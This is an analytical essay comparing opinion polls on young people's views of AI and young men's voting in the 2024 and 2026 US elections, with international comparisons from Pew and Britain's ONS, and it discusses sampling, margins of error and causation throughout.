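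Harvard asked nothing about AI in spring 2026. In the autumn, according to The Harvard Crimson, 64% said that AI replacing jobs was a serious threat to their long-term financial security. This is almost no evidence of a change from the previous year's 59%, even though the five-point difference would pass a significance test, because the questions differed. The earlier question was about job prospects and accepted "minor threat" as an answer, while the later one was about financial security and asked how serious the threat was.

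Gallup has better evidence of change because it repeated its questions. Among employed members of Generation Z, the share who thought AI's risks in the workforce outweighed its benefits rose from 37% in 2025 to 48% in 2026, while the share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 20% to 15%. Even with only 500 workers in each year's sample, the margin of error for the 11-point rise would be about 7 points. Among the employed Gen Z respondents, 69% put more trust in work done without AI and 28% in work done with its help.

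In the Axios poll, 27% of respondents believed that they or someone they knew had already lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Only 3%, about 30 respondents, meant themselves, and 24% meant someone else. Many people can hear about the same dismissal, so the 24% figure is a poor guide to how common such dismissals are. If 3% of young adults had lost a job this way, anyone with nine friends of the same age would have about a one-in-four chance of knowing someone who had. The respondents are also reporting what they believe about an employer's motives. Cyrus Beschloss, who runs Generation Lab, told Axios that it was "easy to point to one faceless thing as the cause".

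In the same poll, 71% felt at least as comfortable with AI as they had a year earlier. That figure includes anyone who was equally uncomfortable in both years, so it is compatible with the rise in concern that McClain and Park found among young adults over roughly the same period.

### Excitement, anger and use

Gallup asks Generation Z whether AI makes them feel various emotions. The table combines "agree" and "strongly agree" responses. The 2025 figures come from Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026).

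| AI makes me | All, 2025 | All, 2026 | Daily users, 2026 | Non-users, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excited | 36 | 22 | 44 | 4 |
| Hopeful | 27 | 18 | 38 | 2 |
| Angry | 22 | 31 | 18 | 59 |
| Anxious | about the same as 2026 | 42 | 28 | 60 |
| Curious | not asked | 49 | 69 | 28 |

With about 1,500 people surveyed each year and typical weighting, the margin of error for a change between years is 4 to 5 points. Excitement and hope fell, and anger rose, by well over that margin. The share using AI daily or weekly hardly changed, at just over half in both years.

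People who don't use AI were 19% of the sample but more than a third of the angry respondents, since 59% of them were angry. Daily users were no angrier than in 2025, so the increase in anger must have come from people who use AI less often or never. Daily users did become less positive about AI, as their excitement fell by 18 points and their hope by 11.

Gallup concludes that frequent use is the strongest predictor of positive feelings about AI, and recommends that employers and schools organise "structured, purposeful AI engagement". The link is strong, but the causation could easily run the other way, because people who hate a technology tend to avoid it. Daily users also liked AI less in 2026 than in 2025, which counts against the view that using it makes people more enthusiastic. However, Gallup's averages can't rule out that the heaviest users of 2025 were a more enthusiastic set of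 people than those of 2026.

The share of respondents who agreed that AI helps them finish work faster fell 10 points to 56%, and the share who thought it speeds up learning fell 7 points to 46%. Eight in ten thought that tools designed to save time would probably make learning harder later. Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski told Axios that the dimming prospects of entry-level workers may be responsible for the anger. That fits the worsening views of young workers, though the survey also covered schoolchildren as young as 14. The Star's *Gen Z is using AI, but doesn't feel great about it* (2026) dates the fieldwork to February and March, before the summer when Pew found a majority of young adults more concerned than excited.

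In Yale's poll, voters under 35 and voters overall agreed on the two greatest risks, misinformation made with AI and a loss of independent thinking. Below those, young voters were much more concerned about AI's effect on the environment, which voters overall ranked second from last. Annenberg found a similar age gap on the environment. Young people already care more about climate change, and some may be judging AI by how much electricity and water its data centres use. Young voters in Yale's poll gave less weight than other voters to job losses among manual workers, sophisticated cyberattacks and the arrival of a superintelligent AI. Yale ran the poll in March, six months before Anthropic's staff publicly warned about superintelligence.

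Yale also found that large majorities of all voters wanted humans to do all or most of various kinds of work, from 88% for decisions about patients' care to 68% for filling in tax forms. Voters under 35 were the most likely to have used AI, and 19% had never interacted with it, compared with 41% of those aged 65 and over.

### Young men and young women

Young men are a little less pessimistic about AI than young women. In Harvard's autumn 2025 poll, 40% of men and 48% of women expected AI to take away more opportunities than it created. This 8-point gap is larger than its margin of error of about 6 points. Only 15% of men and 12% of women expected AI to create more opportunities than it took away, a difference that could be chance. Even among young men, more than twice as many expected a net loss of opportunities as expected a net gain.

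Among adults of all ages the gender gap takes a different form. Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) gives these results from February 2026:

| Expected effect over the next 20 years | Men | Women | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good for society | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| Bad for society | 36 | 43 | 7 |
| Good for them personally | 29 | 17 | 12 |
| Bad for them personally | 27 | 33 | 6 |

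Pew interviewed over 5,000 people, so the margin of error on each gap is about 3 points, and all four gaps are larger than that. Men differed from women mainly in being more optimistic. They were about twice as likely as women to expect AI to be good for society, and slightly more of them expected it to help them personally than to harm them. The young men in Harvard's poll were not similarly optimistic, but Harvard asked about opportunities, which is a narrower question than AI's whole effect on a person's life. Someone who expects AI to bring better medical care and worse job prospects would answer the two questions differently.

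A difference in use is unlikely to explain why young women are warier of AI than young men. In Gallup's survey, 54% of male and 50% of female members of Generation Z used AI at least weekly, a difference within the margin of error. But female respondents were much more likely than male ones to think AI tools would very likely make learning harder. Yale found a similar difference in caution among voters of all ages. In every situation it asked about, women were more likely than men to want humans to do all the work without AI.

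### Are younger men the keenest group?

The claim that young men view AI most favourably owes a good deal to Navigator Research. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reports its survey of registered voters from 4 to 8 December 2025, in which 49% of voters had a favourable view of AI, including 57% of men and 63% of "younger" men. Among women, 41% had a favourable view and 48% an unfavourable one. Net favourability was +17 among Republicans, +2 among Democrats and −8 among independents.

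"Younger" here means under 55. Most men in that group are over 30, and Navigator's result is compatible with almost any opinion among those under 30. If men under 30 made up a quarter of the group, its 63% could come from 45% among them and 69% among the rest, or from 75% among them and 59% among the rest. A 50-year-old man with an office job and a high income belongs to several of the groups that Navigator found most favourable to AI, and men like him may account for more of this result than students do.

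The sample is another reason for caution, because Navigator recruits volunteers online and checks them against a voter file. In Mercer's experiment, that kind of check made the supposed under-30s less reliable, and bogus respondents could make younger men look fonder of AI than they are. The main sample of 1,000 voters probably included about 250 men under 55, for a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance can't explain their 22-point difference from women as a whole. But a sample of 1,000 might include only 70 men under 30.

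The date of Navigator's survey probably matters more than its progressive backing. Navigator ran the survey a month after Harvard's, before most of the 2026 surveys in which young adults' opinions had worsened. Its clients might like to hear that AI is unpopular with some voters, but a question that asks only for a favourable or unfavourable opinion leaves little room to steer the answers.

Frequent use is another reason to expect some enthusiasm. In Navigator's survey, 23% of men under 55 used AI tools several times a day, compared with 15% of all voters, and the most frequent users liked AI most. But a majority of those with a favourable view of AI wanted more regulation, as did 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans.

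### Young Republican men

None of these pollsters reports views of AI by age, gender and party together, so their published results can't show whether young Republican men differ from young Democratic men. Harvard's sample is big enough to attempt this comparison. If 60% of young Republicans are men and 60% of young Democrats are women, the autumn 2025 poll included about 305 Republican men and 230 Democratic men, and the margin of error on the gap between them would be about 12 points. In the Axios poll, the two groups would number about 170 and 160, for a margin of about 13 points.

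Harvard's published figures do allow a rough estimate. With the same 60% shares, the different party make-up of the two sexes accounts for less than 2 points of the 8-point gender gap, so young women must be more pessimistic than young men within at least some of the party groups. If the gap between men and women were the same size in each group, these shares would expect AI to take away opportunities:

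| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Young Republicans | 34 | 41 |
| Young Democrats | 48 | 55 |

On these estimates, young Republican men are the least worried of the four groups, and the gap between parties is about twice the gap between men and women. The four numbers match the published totals for each party and each sex, but other combinations would too. For example, young Republican women might be no more worried than the men, with the whole gender gap among Democrats and independents.

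### How much AI matters to young voters

Whether young people rank AI as an important issue depends on how the pollster asks, as it does for adults generally. The spring 2026 results come from Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026). The 79% in the last row comes from Peck and Talev's *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump* (2026).

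| Poll and method | AI | Cost of living or the economy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harvard, spring 2026: name the issue that concerns you most | No separate category | 28 |
| Yale, March 2026, all voters: choose the more important of two issues | 24 | 84 |
| Harvard, autumn 2026: is this a serious threat to your financial security? | 64 | 79 |

When Harvard let people answer in their own words, so few mentioned AI that it didn't get its own category, even though housing and other issues that only 1% named had one. The autumn 2025 results had no AI category either. Harvard's coders may have put some worries about AI under jobs, but jobs and unemployment together made up only 1% or 2% of answers.

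The 64% in autumn 2026 comes from a question in which respondents could call every item serious, and many did. On the same question, 68% called trade wars serious, and 68% said the same of the power of large corporations.

In Yale's survey, each voter saw several pairs of issues from a list of 30 and chose the one in each pair that mattered more to their vote. AI won 24% of its pairings, which doesn't mean that 24% of voters ranked it first. An average issue wins half. Healthcare and democracy each won 75% and corruption won 72%, while AI finished near the bottom, just behind China and the war in Ukraine (both 27%).

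These win rates also give a rough estimate of how often the cost of living would beat AI if the two were paired directly. The cost of living won 84% of its pairings, or odds of 5.25 to 1, and AI won 24%, or odds of about 0.32 to 1. Dividing the first odds by the second gives about 17 to 1, so the cost of living would win about 94% of pairings with AI. This assumes that every issue faced equally strong opponents, which random pairing roughly ensures.

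Voters under 35 probably gave AI a similar rank. Yale lists the issues they chose over 10 points more often than voters overall did: housing, schools, higher education, abortion, climate change, acceptance of gay people, and acceptance of transgender people. AI isn't among them, so they can't have chosen it in more than about 34% of its pairings. Their top priorities were the same four as other voters', plus housing.

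AI may have become more prominent later in 2026. 千龙网's *民调：近七成美国年轻人忧虑美国未来* (2026), a Chinese news report on Harvard's autumn poll, lists AI among the priorities of young people who were at least as likely as not to vote, along with foreign wars, deportation methods and social security. These ranked below the cost of living, which 91% of registered voters in that group called important to their vote, and corruption, at 88%. Inflation and the economy were also the chief concerns in YouGov's *Alliance for Youth Power September 2026 youth survey* (2026) of 3,310 voters aged 18 to 29 in battleground states, where corruption was prominent too.

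An opinion about AI can change someone's vote only if they care about it more than the issues that would lead them to vote differently, and think one party would handle AI better. Few young voters seem to meet the first condition. In Harvard's autumn 2026 poll, 63% of likely young voters described their vote as opposition to Trump and his policies, and 77% of all respondents disapproved of his handling of the economy. Someone who had already decided to vote against the president because of prices did not need AI as a reason.

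Worry about AI could still be correlated with voting Democratic, even if it didn't cause anyone to vote that way. A young man who has applied for a hundred jobs without a reply may blame AI, the economy and the president. If enough people react this way, a poll would find that people who fear AI tend to vote Democratic, though the job search caused both the fear and the vote.

AI could have an indirect effect even if few people name it as their most important issue. Someone who fears for their career because of AI may well answer "the economy" when a pollster asks what matters most. Harvard's autumn 2025 poll gives this idea only modest support. Although 59% of respondents called AI a threat to their job prospects, 10% chose jobs as the economic issue the government should address first, while 37% chose inflation.

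The Democrats' 32-point lead on AI among young voters in the September 2026 Times/Siena poll also looks less informative given Harvard's results. In Harvard's poll a few weeks later, Democrats led the race for Congress by 37 points among young likely voters and by 21 among all young registered voters. Young people in that poll also trusted Democrats more than Republicans on every issue except drug trafficking, according to the Chinese report. Given these broad leads, a Democratic lead of about 32 points on AI would be expected.

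## How young men voted in 2024 and 2026

Five sources estimate Trump's share of the vote among men aged 18 to 29 in 2024, and their figures range from 46% to 56%. The highest is from AP VoteCast, a survey of voters for the Associated Press, and was reported in American Survey Center's *2024 Election Edition* (2024) two days after the election. The lowest is from Pew, and is up from 39% in 2020. *The Gen Z Midterm Vote and What It Means* (2026) reports both Pew figures. Its author, Melissa Deckman, heads PRRI, an institute that polls on religion and politics.

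The other three figures fall in between. Political Wire's *Young Voters Turn Their Backs On Trump and His Party* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis of its polling with Siena University. Alliance for Youth Power's *September 2026 youth survey* (2026) cites Catalist, a progressive voter-data firm. Contreras (2026), in *Gen Z dumps Republicans*, cites Edison Research's exit poll, in which 51% of young men voted for a Democrat for the House of Representatives.

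| Source | What it measured | Republican share of young men, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AP VoteCast | Vote for president | 56 |
| New York Times/Siena | Support for president | 55 |
| Catalist | Vote for president | about 55 |
| Edison exit poll | Vote for the House | about 48 |
| Pew | Vote for president, checked against turnout records | 46 |

Trump gained 7 points among young men between 2020 and 2024 according to Pew's figures, and probably at least 10 according to VoteCast's. The Los Angeles Times' *Young men swung to the right for Trump* (2024) reports that Biden won about the same share of young men in VoteCast's 2020 survey as Trump won in 2024. Young white men were Trump's strongest group, at 63% in VoteCast, but he gained among others too. According to the Young Men Research Project's *Catalist report highlights young men's rightward shift in 2024*, Democratic support fell from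 85% to 75% among young Black men and from 63% to 47% among young Latino men.

### Why the 2024 figures differ

VoteCast was built for an electorate that often votes by mail. According to *AP VoteCast*, an encyclopaedia article, it reached people online and by telephone instead of only outside polling places. In 2024 it interviewed more than 120,000 voters and relied on their own reports of how they had voted. The Times and Siena poll registered voters by telephone, and their figure measures support for Trump, which is not quite the same as votes for him.

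Pew's method is stricter. *Behind Trump's 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition* (Hartig, Keeter and colleagues, 2025) explains that Pew surveyed its panel a week after the election, then looked for each adult citizen on it in three commercial copies of the states' turnout records. Pew found 94% of these citizens in at least one file and treated the rest as nonvoters. It counted people as voters only if they said they had voted and had a record of voting.

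Turnout records show who voted but not for whom, so Catalist estimates the vote by combining them with polls and Census data. Its 55% figure for young men is therefore not fully independent of other pollsters' work. The figure is also rounded, and the slide it comes from shows young women voting about 70–30 for Harris. That implies a gender gap of about 25 points, but Young Men Research Project quotes Catalist's gap as 17 points. The figure for men is still probably sound, because it fits the fall in Democratic support that Catalist reported among young Black and Latino men.

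People who falsely claim to have voted could explain only a small part of the difference between VoteCast and Pew. If Trump's true share of young men's votes was Pew's 46%, and 60% of the young men who falsely claimed to have voted backed him, they would have to make up 71% of VoteCast's young men to raise his share to 56%. Even if 80% of them backed him, they would have to make up 29%.

Pew's panel may also include too few of the young men who moved to Trump. Panellists answer two or three surveys a month, sometimes for years, and young men willing to do that are probably more interested in politics than other young men. Catalist found that the Democrats' losses among young Latino men were largest, at 17 points, among irregular voters. Pew weights its sample to match overall turnout and the national vote, but that can't fully correct the results for a group as small as men under 30.

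Chance probably also explains part of the difference. Pew's panel has nearly 10,000 members, of whom perhaps 300 were men under 30 who voted. The margin of error on Pew's 46% figure would be about 7 points, compared with less than 2 for VoteCast. A 10-point difference is too big to be chance alone, but a true figure of 52% or 53% would be within Pew's margin and close to the other estimates. Trump probably won a narrow majority of young men.

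Pew's 7-point rise since 2020 is not conclusive by itself either, because the margin of error for a change between two groups of 300 is nearly 10 points. Pew's larger group of men under 50 is better evidence. They backed Biden by 53% to 43% in 2020 and Trump by 49% to 48% in 2024. With perhaps 1,300 voters each time, the 6-point rise in Trump's share is larger than the margin of error of about 4.7 points. The Liberal Patriot's *A Final, Comprehensive Look at How Trump Won in 2024* also concludes that the studies that checked turnout records confirmed a shift among younger men.

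### Whether young men became more conservative

Young men mostly describe themselves as they did before, which suggests that their vote did not reflect a new outlook. *Ahead of the Midterms, Are Gen Z Women and Men Diverging Politically?* (Deckman 2026) summarises Gallup's series on ideology, in which women under 30 have become far more liberal since 2000 while young men's views have stayed largely steady. PRRI's surveys find that men in Generation Z are more often moderate than either liberal or conservative. Since Trump's re-election, they have become hardly more likely to call themselves conservative or to identify with a religion, and they don't attend services more often.

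Party identification also gives little sign that young men converted to the Republican Party. In Harvard's autumn 2025 poll, only a quarter of young adults called themselves Republicans, though that figure includes women. Many young men who voted for Trump may never have thought of themselves as Republicans, so they would not have had to leave the party when they stopped supporting him.

Turnout explains some of the shift. CIRCLE, a research centre at Tufts University that studies young voters, estimates that 41% of young men voted in 2024, down 3 points from 2020 (Sabgir, 2026, *Five Questions about Young Men and Gen Z These Midterms*). Turnout fell most among young Black and Hispanic men, who also swung hardest to Trump. Across 15 battleground states, it fell from about 53% to 48% among young Hispanic men and by about 5 points among young Black men, but by only 2 points among young white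 men.

Lower turnout among Democrats can explain at most part of the shift. If all the young men missing from the 2024 electorate had been Biden voters, Trump's share would have risen from Pew's 39% to about 42%, less than halfway to 46%. Among young Hispanic men, the same assumption would cut the Democratic share from 63% to about 59%, but Catalist found 47%.

A small net fall in turnout can hide much larger movements in and out of the electorate, as Hartig and colleagues at Pew found among voters of all ages. Of Biden's 2020 voters, 15% didn't vote in 2024, compared with 11% of Trump's. Only 6% of Biden's voters switched to Trump or another candidate. People who voted in 2024 after being eligible but not voting in 2020 favoured Trump by 54% to 42%. Pew concluded that his gains among Hispanic, Black and Asian voters came largely from changes in who turned out, and that few people switched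 sides.

Voters who had been too young to vote in 2020 weren't especially keen on Trump. He led by 12 points among people who had skipped that election, but by 7 once these younger voters were included, so they must have been less favourable to him. They include women, who lean Democratic, so this doesn't settle how the youngest men voted. But it casts doubt on the idea that a new conservative generation carried him to victory.

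### The case for a lasting realignment

The best argument that young men have moved away from Democrats for good is that the shift began well before 2024. According to Catalist figures reported by Young Men Research Project, 94% of young Black men and 71% of young Latino men backed Barack Obama in 2012. By 2020 the Democratic share had fallen by 9 points among young Black men and 8 among young Latino men, and by 2024 it had fallen by another 10 and 16. A one-off reaction to inflation would not produce losses in both periods. Over the same 12 years, the gap between young women's and young men's support for Democrats grew from 8 points to 17, wider than in any older generation.

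The American Survey Center, directed by the political scientist Daniel Cox, has been the most persistent in arguing that young men and women have diverged politically. Ten months before the election, its newsletter suggested that this might happen, and it later described the result as confirmation. On this view, the vote reflects differences in social attitudes and personal experience, which change more slowly than opinions of a president. Contreras mentions a study by the organisation More in Common that identified a group of young Trump supporters with more hard-line views on gender roles and religion.

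Much of the gap between the sexes opened because women moved left, which weakens this case. Gallup's series shows no shift among young men. Democrats' losses among Black and Latino men are harder to explain away, but they don't show that these men had become committed Republicans. According to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats made gains with young men in 2025*, strategists in both parties accepted that young men were responding mainly to economic conditions and had little attachment to either party. If so, they were always likely to turn against whichever party was in power when the economy next did badly.

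### The swing back in 2026

Two large surveys of the midterm vote both found that young men voted heavily for Democrats, though their figures differ. CIRCLE's first analysis, *In Shift From 2024, Young Men, White Youth, Non-College Youth*, dated 4 November, used a survey by the polling company SSRS and found that 65% of young men and 77% of young women voted for Democratic House candidates. Three days later, *How Republicans got swept away by the blue tsunami in six charts* (Mesa, 2026) gave SSRS's updated figures for young men as 66% Democratic and 31% Republican.

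CIRCLE changed to a survey by NORC, the research institute that had run VoteCast. CIRCLE's *Youth Voter Turnout Second-Highest for a Midterm Election in Last 30 Years* reports that young men voted 59% Democratic and 37% Republican, and that young women voted 70% Democratic. The Republican share of young men is 31% or 37%, depending on the survey. Because 66–31 is also NORC's result for young voters of both sexes, a headline using those numbers could be about young men or about all young voters.

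Each survey interviewed enough people that a 6-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. SSRS combined the old exit poll with VoteCast's methods. It reached people by post, telephone, text message and online, interviewed some at polling places, and matched the rest to registration lists. Some respondents were online volunteers, who are a weak source of data on under-30s even after matching. NORC's *Civic Health & Elections Project* surveyed more than 85,000 registered voters, including people who don't vote, in the week before Election Day, so some presumably said how they intended to vote. Neither survey is clearly better for measuring how young men voted.

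The apparent size of the swing depends even more on which 2024 survey is the starting point. The table uses the updated figures and shows the Democratic lead in percentage points, with Republican leads as negative numbers.

| 2024 survey | 2026 survey | Lead in 2024 | Lead in 2026 | Swing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edison exit poll (House) | SSRS | 3 | 35 | 32 |
| AP VoteCast (president) | NORC | −14 | 22 | 36 |
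| Edison exit poll (House) | NORC | 3 | 22 | 19 |
| AP VoteCast (president) | SSRS | −14 | 35 | 49 |

Articles about the election have used all four pairings. The first two rows, which give 32 and 36 points, are the fairest comparisons because SSRS built on Edison's exit poll and NORC ran both of its surveys. The VoteCast pairing compares a vote for president with a vote for the House, but this makes little difference. CIRCLE reports that young voters in Edison's 2024 data favoured House Democrats by 14 points and Harris by 11.

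In NORC's figures, young white men went from 63–35 for Trump to 54–43 for Democrats, and young Latino men went from 49–47 for Trump to 65–28 for Democrats. CIRCLE calls the change among Latino men the more dramatic, but both groups swung by 39 points. Republicans lost ground both among white men, where they had been strongest, and among Latino men, where their gains were newest. The gap between men and women also narrowed, from 16 points on Trump's share in VoteCast to 11 points on the Democratic share in NORC's survey.

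Young men's approval of Trump's performance fell before the vote, from 36% in 2025 to 29% in 2026 in PRRI's annual survey. That was level with young women, whose approval hadn't changed. PRRI interviewed 400 young men each year, so the margin of error for a change is about 8 points, and the fall is less certain than the vote result that followed. Only 29% of young men thought the United States was justified in striking Iran. Deckman notes that Trump had promised, on podcasts popular with young men, not to start new wars.

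### A midterm is a smaller election

Far fewer young people vote in midterms than in presidential elections, and those who vote in midterms follow politics more closely. CIRCLE estimates youth turnout in 2026 at 27%, give or take 2 points, and warns that estimates based on exit polls can be too high. Among young men, 41% voted in 2024 and perhaps a quarter in 2026, so the two groups of voters can lean differently.

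Pre-election polls suggest that many of the young men who had voted for Trump stayed home in 2026. In October the Times/Siena analysis found Democrats leading by 1 point among young men, with about 10% undecided. If every undecided man had voted Democratic, the lead would have been 11 points, half the 22-point lead in NORC's survey. Harvard's autumn poll also found a wider Democratic lead among likely young voters than among all registered young voters. Sabgir cites early-voting data in which young Republicans were "largely absent" in Florida and North Carolina.

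Some men did switch parties. Mesa reports that among all 2026 voters who recalled backing Trump in 2024, 91% voted for a Republican House candidate and 7% for a Democrat. Third Way's *Where Do Young Men Stand Ahead of the 2026 Midterms* found that 8% of young men who had voted for Trump planned to vote for a Democrat. In Alliance for Youth Power's survey of battleground states, only about 80% of young people who had voted Republican before intended to do so again, which suggests more movement, though some of the rest were undecided.

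A rough calculation shows how many voters would have had to stay home. It assumes that all of Harris's voters stayed Democratic and ignores people who didn't vote in 2024.

| Trump's share of young men in 2024 | Trump voters who switched | Their turnout, relative to Harris voters', needed to reach 59–37 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 56 (VoteCast) | 8 | 54% |
| 56 (VoteCast) | 20 | 70% |
| 46 (Pew) | 8 | 80% |

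If VoteCast's 2024 figure is right, the young men who backed Trump must have stayed home in huge numbers in 2026 or switched parties more often than they told pollsters they would. If Pew's is right, an ordinary loss of enthusiasm would be enough to explain the 2026 result. Contreras is right that the surveys can't distinguish between men changing parties and a change in which men voted. Pew should be able to, since it questions many of the same people after each election. Its validated figures for 2026 are due in spring 2027.

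Compared with earlier midterms, 2026 looks much less unusual, and the 2024 presidential election stands out more. Catalist, as cited by Third Way, estimated that Democrats won 62% of young men in 2018 and 58% in 2022. NORC's 59% for 2026 is almost the same as Catalist's 2022 figure, and SSRS's 66% is 8 points higher. Among Pew's validated voters, Republicans won 31% of young men in 2022, the same as SSRS's figure for 2026 and below NORC's.

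The best remaining evidence for a realignment comes from comparing 2022 with 2026. Republicans narrowly won the House in 2022, while Democrats won at least 253 of its 435 seats in 2026. If NORC is right that young men voted about the same way in both years, they became more Republican relative to the rest of the country, which moved toward Democrats. If SSRS is right, young men moved with the country. Pew's report should also help decide which is right.

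### Whether AI played a part

No major survey of the 2024 election seems to have tested AI as a reason for young men's votes. Young voters gave mostly economic reasons. The Tufts Daily's *CIRCLE releases preliminary findings about youth voting patterns in 2024 election* (2024) reports that a majority named the economy as the main issue driving their vote, and Connecticut Public (2025) reports that many chose Trump for his pledge to tackle inflation. Young adults were also less worried about AI than older adults in 2024, so AI is unlikely to have caused a large shift in their votes in either direction.

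The 2026 surveys did ask about the data centres that run AI, but none of the published results on the subject are for young men. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of all voters in the SSRS survey, and that most people who opposed having one nearby voted Democratic. However, most Republicans also opposed them and still voted Republican. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on the issue among battleground voters, from a poll publicised by Climate Power, an environmental campaign group.

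Other questions produced very low percentages. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) acknowledges that only 3% of voters in an October NBC News poll named data centres as the country's most important issue. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a panel that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" among things that drove votes. The CBS figure shows that people cared about data centres, but Buchanan's figure shows that almost nobody chose a candidate because of AI.

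Mills reports that the side opposed to data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Republican and Democratic areas. Voters who wanted to stop a data centre could often do so without changing party. Reason argues that anger about data centres added to a wider anger about prices, since voters' main objection is to higher electricity bills. It also notes that Democrats who advertised on the issue tended to do worse than those who didn't.

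These percentages put a rough limit on AI's direct effect. If AI was the main reason for the votes of 1% of young men, and all of them switched from a Republican to a Democrat, the Democratic lead would grow by 2 points. At 3% it would grow by 6 points, while the smallest estimate of the swing is 19. Young men could have cared more about AI than other voters did, but CIRCLE's results for both sexes don't suggest that they did. Asked for the country's top three issues, 52% of young voters chose the economy and jobs, 42% health care and 27% the war in Iran. The only other issues that more than a fifth chose were immigration, education and climate change.

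Opposition to Trump was a much more common motive. About 6 in 10 voters under 30 said it was one reason for their House vote, compared with about 4 in 10 of those aged 45 and over, according to Associated Press' *Democrats won back support from five key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026). In CIRCLE's analysis, 73% of young voters who felt they were falling behind financially voted Democratic, compared with 51% of those who felt they were getting ahead.

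AI could have contributed to that feeling. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the same panel as Buchanan that young union members in Michigan were afraid of what AI would do to the careers they were starting. No published survey has tested whether such fears affected how young men voted. NORC's survey covered both AI and voting, and its data are public. As a first check, an analyst could compare the votes of young men who fear AI with the votes of those who don't, at similar levels of income and approval of Trump.

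## Age and politics in other countries

Other countries offer a rough check on the American pattern, because people there use the same chatbots under different governments. If Trump's return to office caused the change in American opinion about AI, opinion elsewhere should have changed less, or differently.

In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited. The share who were more concerned ranged from 16% in South Korea to 50% in Italy and the United States.

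### Age gaps in Pew's survey

Older adults were significantly more worried than younger ones in 19 of the 25 countries. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited in ten of them.

| Country | 18–34 | 50 and over | Gap | All adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greece | 18 | 59 | 41 | 47 |
| Brazil | 32 | 60 | 28 | 48 |
| Italy | 34 | 58 | 24 | 50 |
| Japan | 14 | 38 | 24 | 28 |
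| France | 25 | 42 | 17 | 35 |
| Australia | 42 | 57 | 15 | 49 |
| Canada | 36 | 51 | 15 | 45 |
| UK | 31 | 46 | 15 | 39 |
| Germany | 20 | 35 | 15 | 29 |
| United States | 47 | 54 | 7 | 50 |

The United States had the smallest age gap of the 19 countries with a significant one, because Americans under 35 were more worried than young adults in any other country in the group, though the 5-point difference from young Australians could be due to chance. Americans over 50 were about as worried as Canadians of that age and less worried than Greeks, Italians or Brazilians. In the six countries without a significant age gap, fewer than a third of all adults were mainly concerned.

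Young Americans may have been unusual even before Trump returned to office. Their level of concern about AI in August 2024 (39%) would have put them between young Canadians and young Australians in Pew's 2025 table. The age ranges and dates don't quite match, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that his presidency made them unusual.

Outside the United States, Pew interviewed an average of about 1,200 people per country, mostly by telephone or face to face. If 300 were under 35 and 500 were over 50, the margin of error on an age gap is about 9 points. Greece's 41-point gap is much larger than that, but the order of the countries in the middle of the table is unreliable. In ten countries, including Greece, Italy and France, older people were less likely to answer the question. Counting only those who answered would widen the gaps there.

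In many of the countries, women, people with less education and people who spent less time online were also more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. In the UK, 47% of women were mainly concerned, compared with 32% of men. Poushter and colleagues don't break concern down by party or ideology, so their survey can't show whether other countries have a party gap in concern like the American one.

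### Britain since 2023

Pew's survey gives only one reading for most of these countries, so it can't show whether young Greeks or Germans have turned against AI since 2024. Britain has better data on change over time because ONS, the national statistics office, has repeatedly asked people whether they agree that AI will benefit them. The table gives the percentage who agreed or strongly agreed. The first row comes from an October 2023 ONS article, the second from six rounds of interviews that ONS pooled, and the third from ONS (2025).

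| Survey | 16–29 | 30–49 | 50–69 | 70 and over | All adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–October 2023 | 46 | 41 | not given | not given | 32 |
| April–June 2024 | 54 | 44 | 28 | 19 | 37 |
| August 2025 | 49 | 48 | 36 | 26 | 41 |
| June 2026 | 47 | 45 | 28 | 16 | 36 |

Young Britons have become slightly less positive about AI since 2024. Agreement fell 7 points by 2026, returning to roughly its 2023 level. The 2024 figure comes from 11,755 interviews with adults of all ages, and the 2026 figure from 3,510. If about a tenth of each sample was under 30, the margin of error on the fall is about 7 points. ONS has also changed the definition of AI it shows respondents several times, which is another reason for caution about small differences.

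Agreement fell most among older people between August 2025 and June 2026, dropping 10 points among those aged 70 and over and 8 points among those aged 50 to 69, compared with 2 points among people under 30. In the United States, opinion worsened most among young adults over about the same period.

Young Britons, like young Americans, are using AI more. The share of Britons under 30 who had used it for work or education in the past year rose from 44% in spring 2024 to 63% in June 2026.

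ONS also asks whether AI brings more risks or more benefits, and those answers have changed far more. The share of adults who thought there were more risks rose from 25% in August 2024 to 38% in June 2026. The 2026 figure was 42% among women and 34% among men, and it did not differ between age groups. A fall in "don't know" answers from 10% to 5% can account for only part of the rise. ONS's 2024 bulletin gives ages only for the optimistic answer, so it is unclear whether young adults started out less worried than older adults and caught up, or all ages moved together. These figures show nothing like young Americans' 20-point turn against AI in Gallup's surveys.

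British evidence up to 2024 gives good support to the older view that young people are simply keener on AI. *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is the fourth round of a government tracker that began in 2021. When asked for one word to describe their feelings about AI, people aged 55 and over mostly gave negative words, while those aged 18 to 34 often said "good" or "smart". Older adults were also less likely to expect AI to benefit society or themselves, even after the analysis adjusted for sex, education, social class and other traits.

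In June 2026, people under 30 were still almost three times as likely as people over 70 to think that AI would benefit them, but they were no less likely to think its risks outweighed its benefits.

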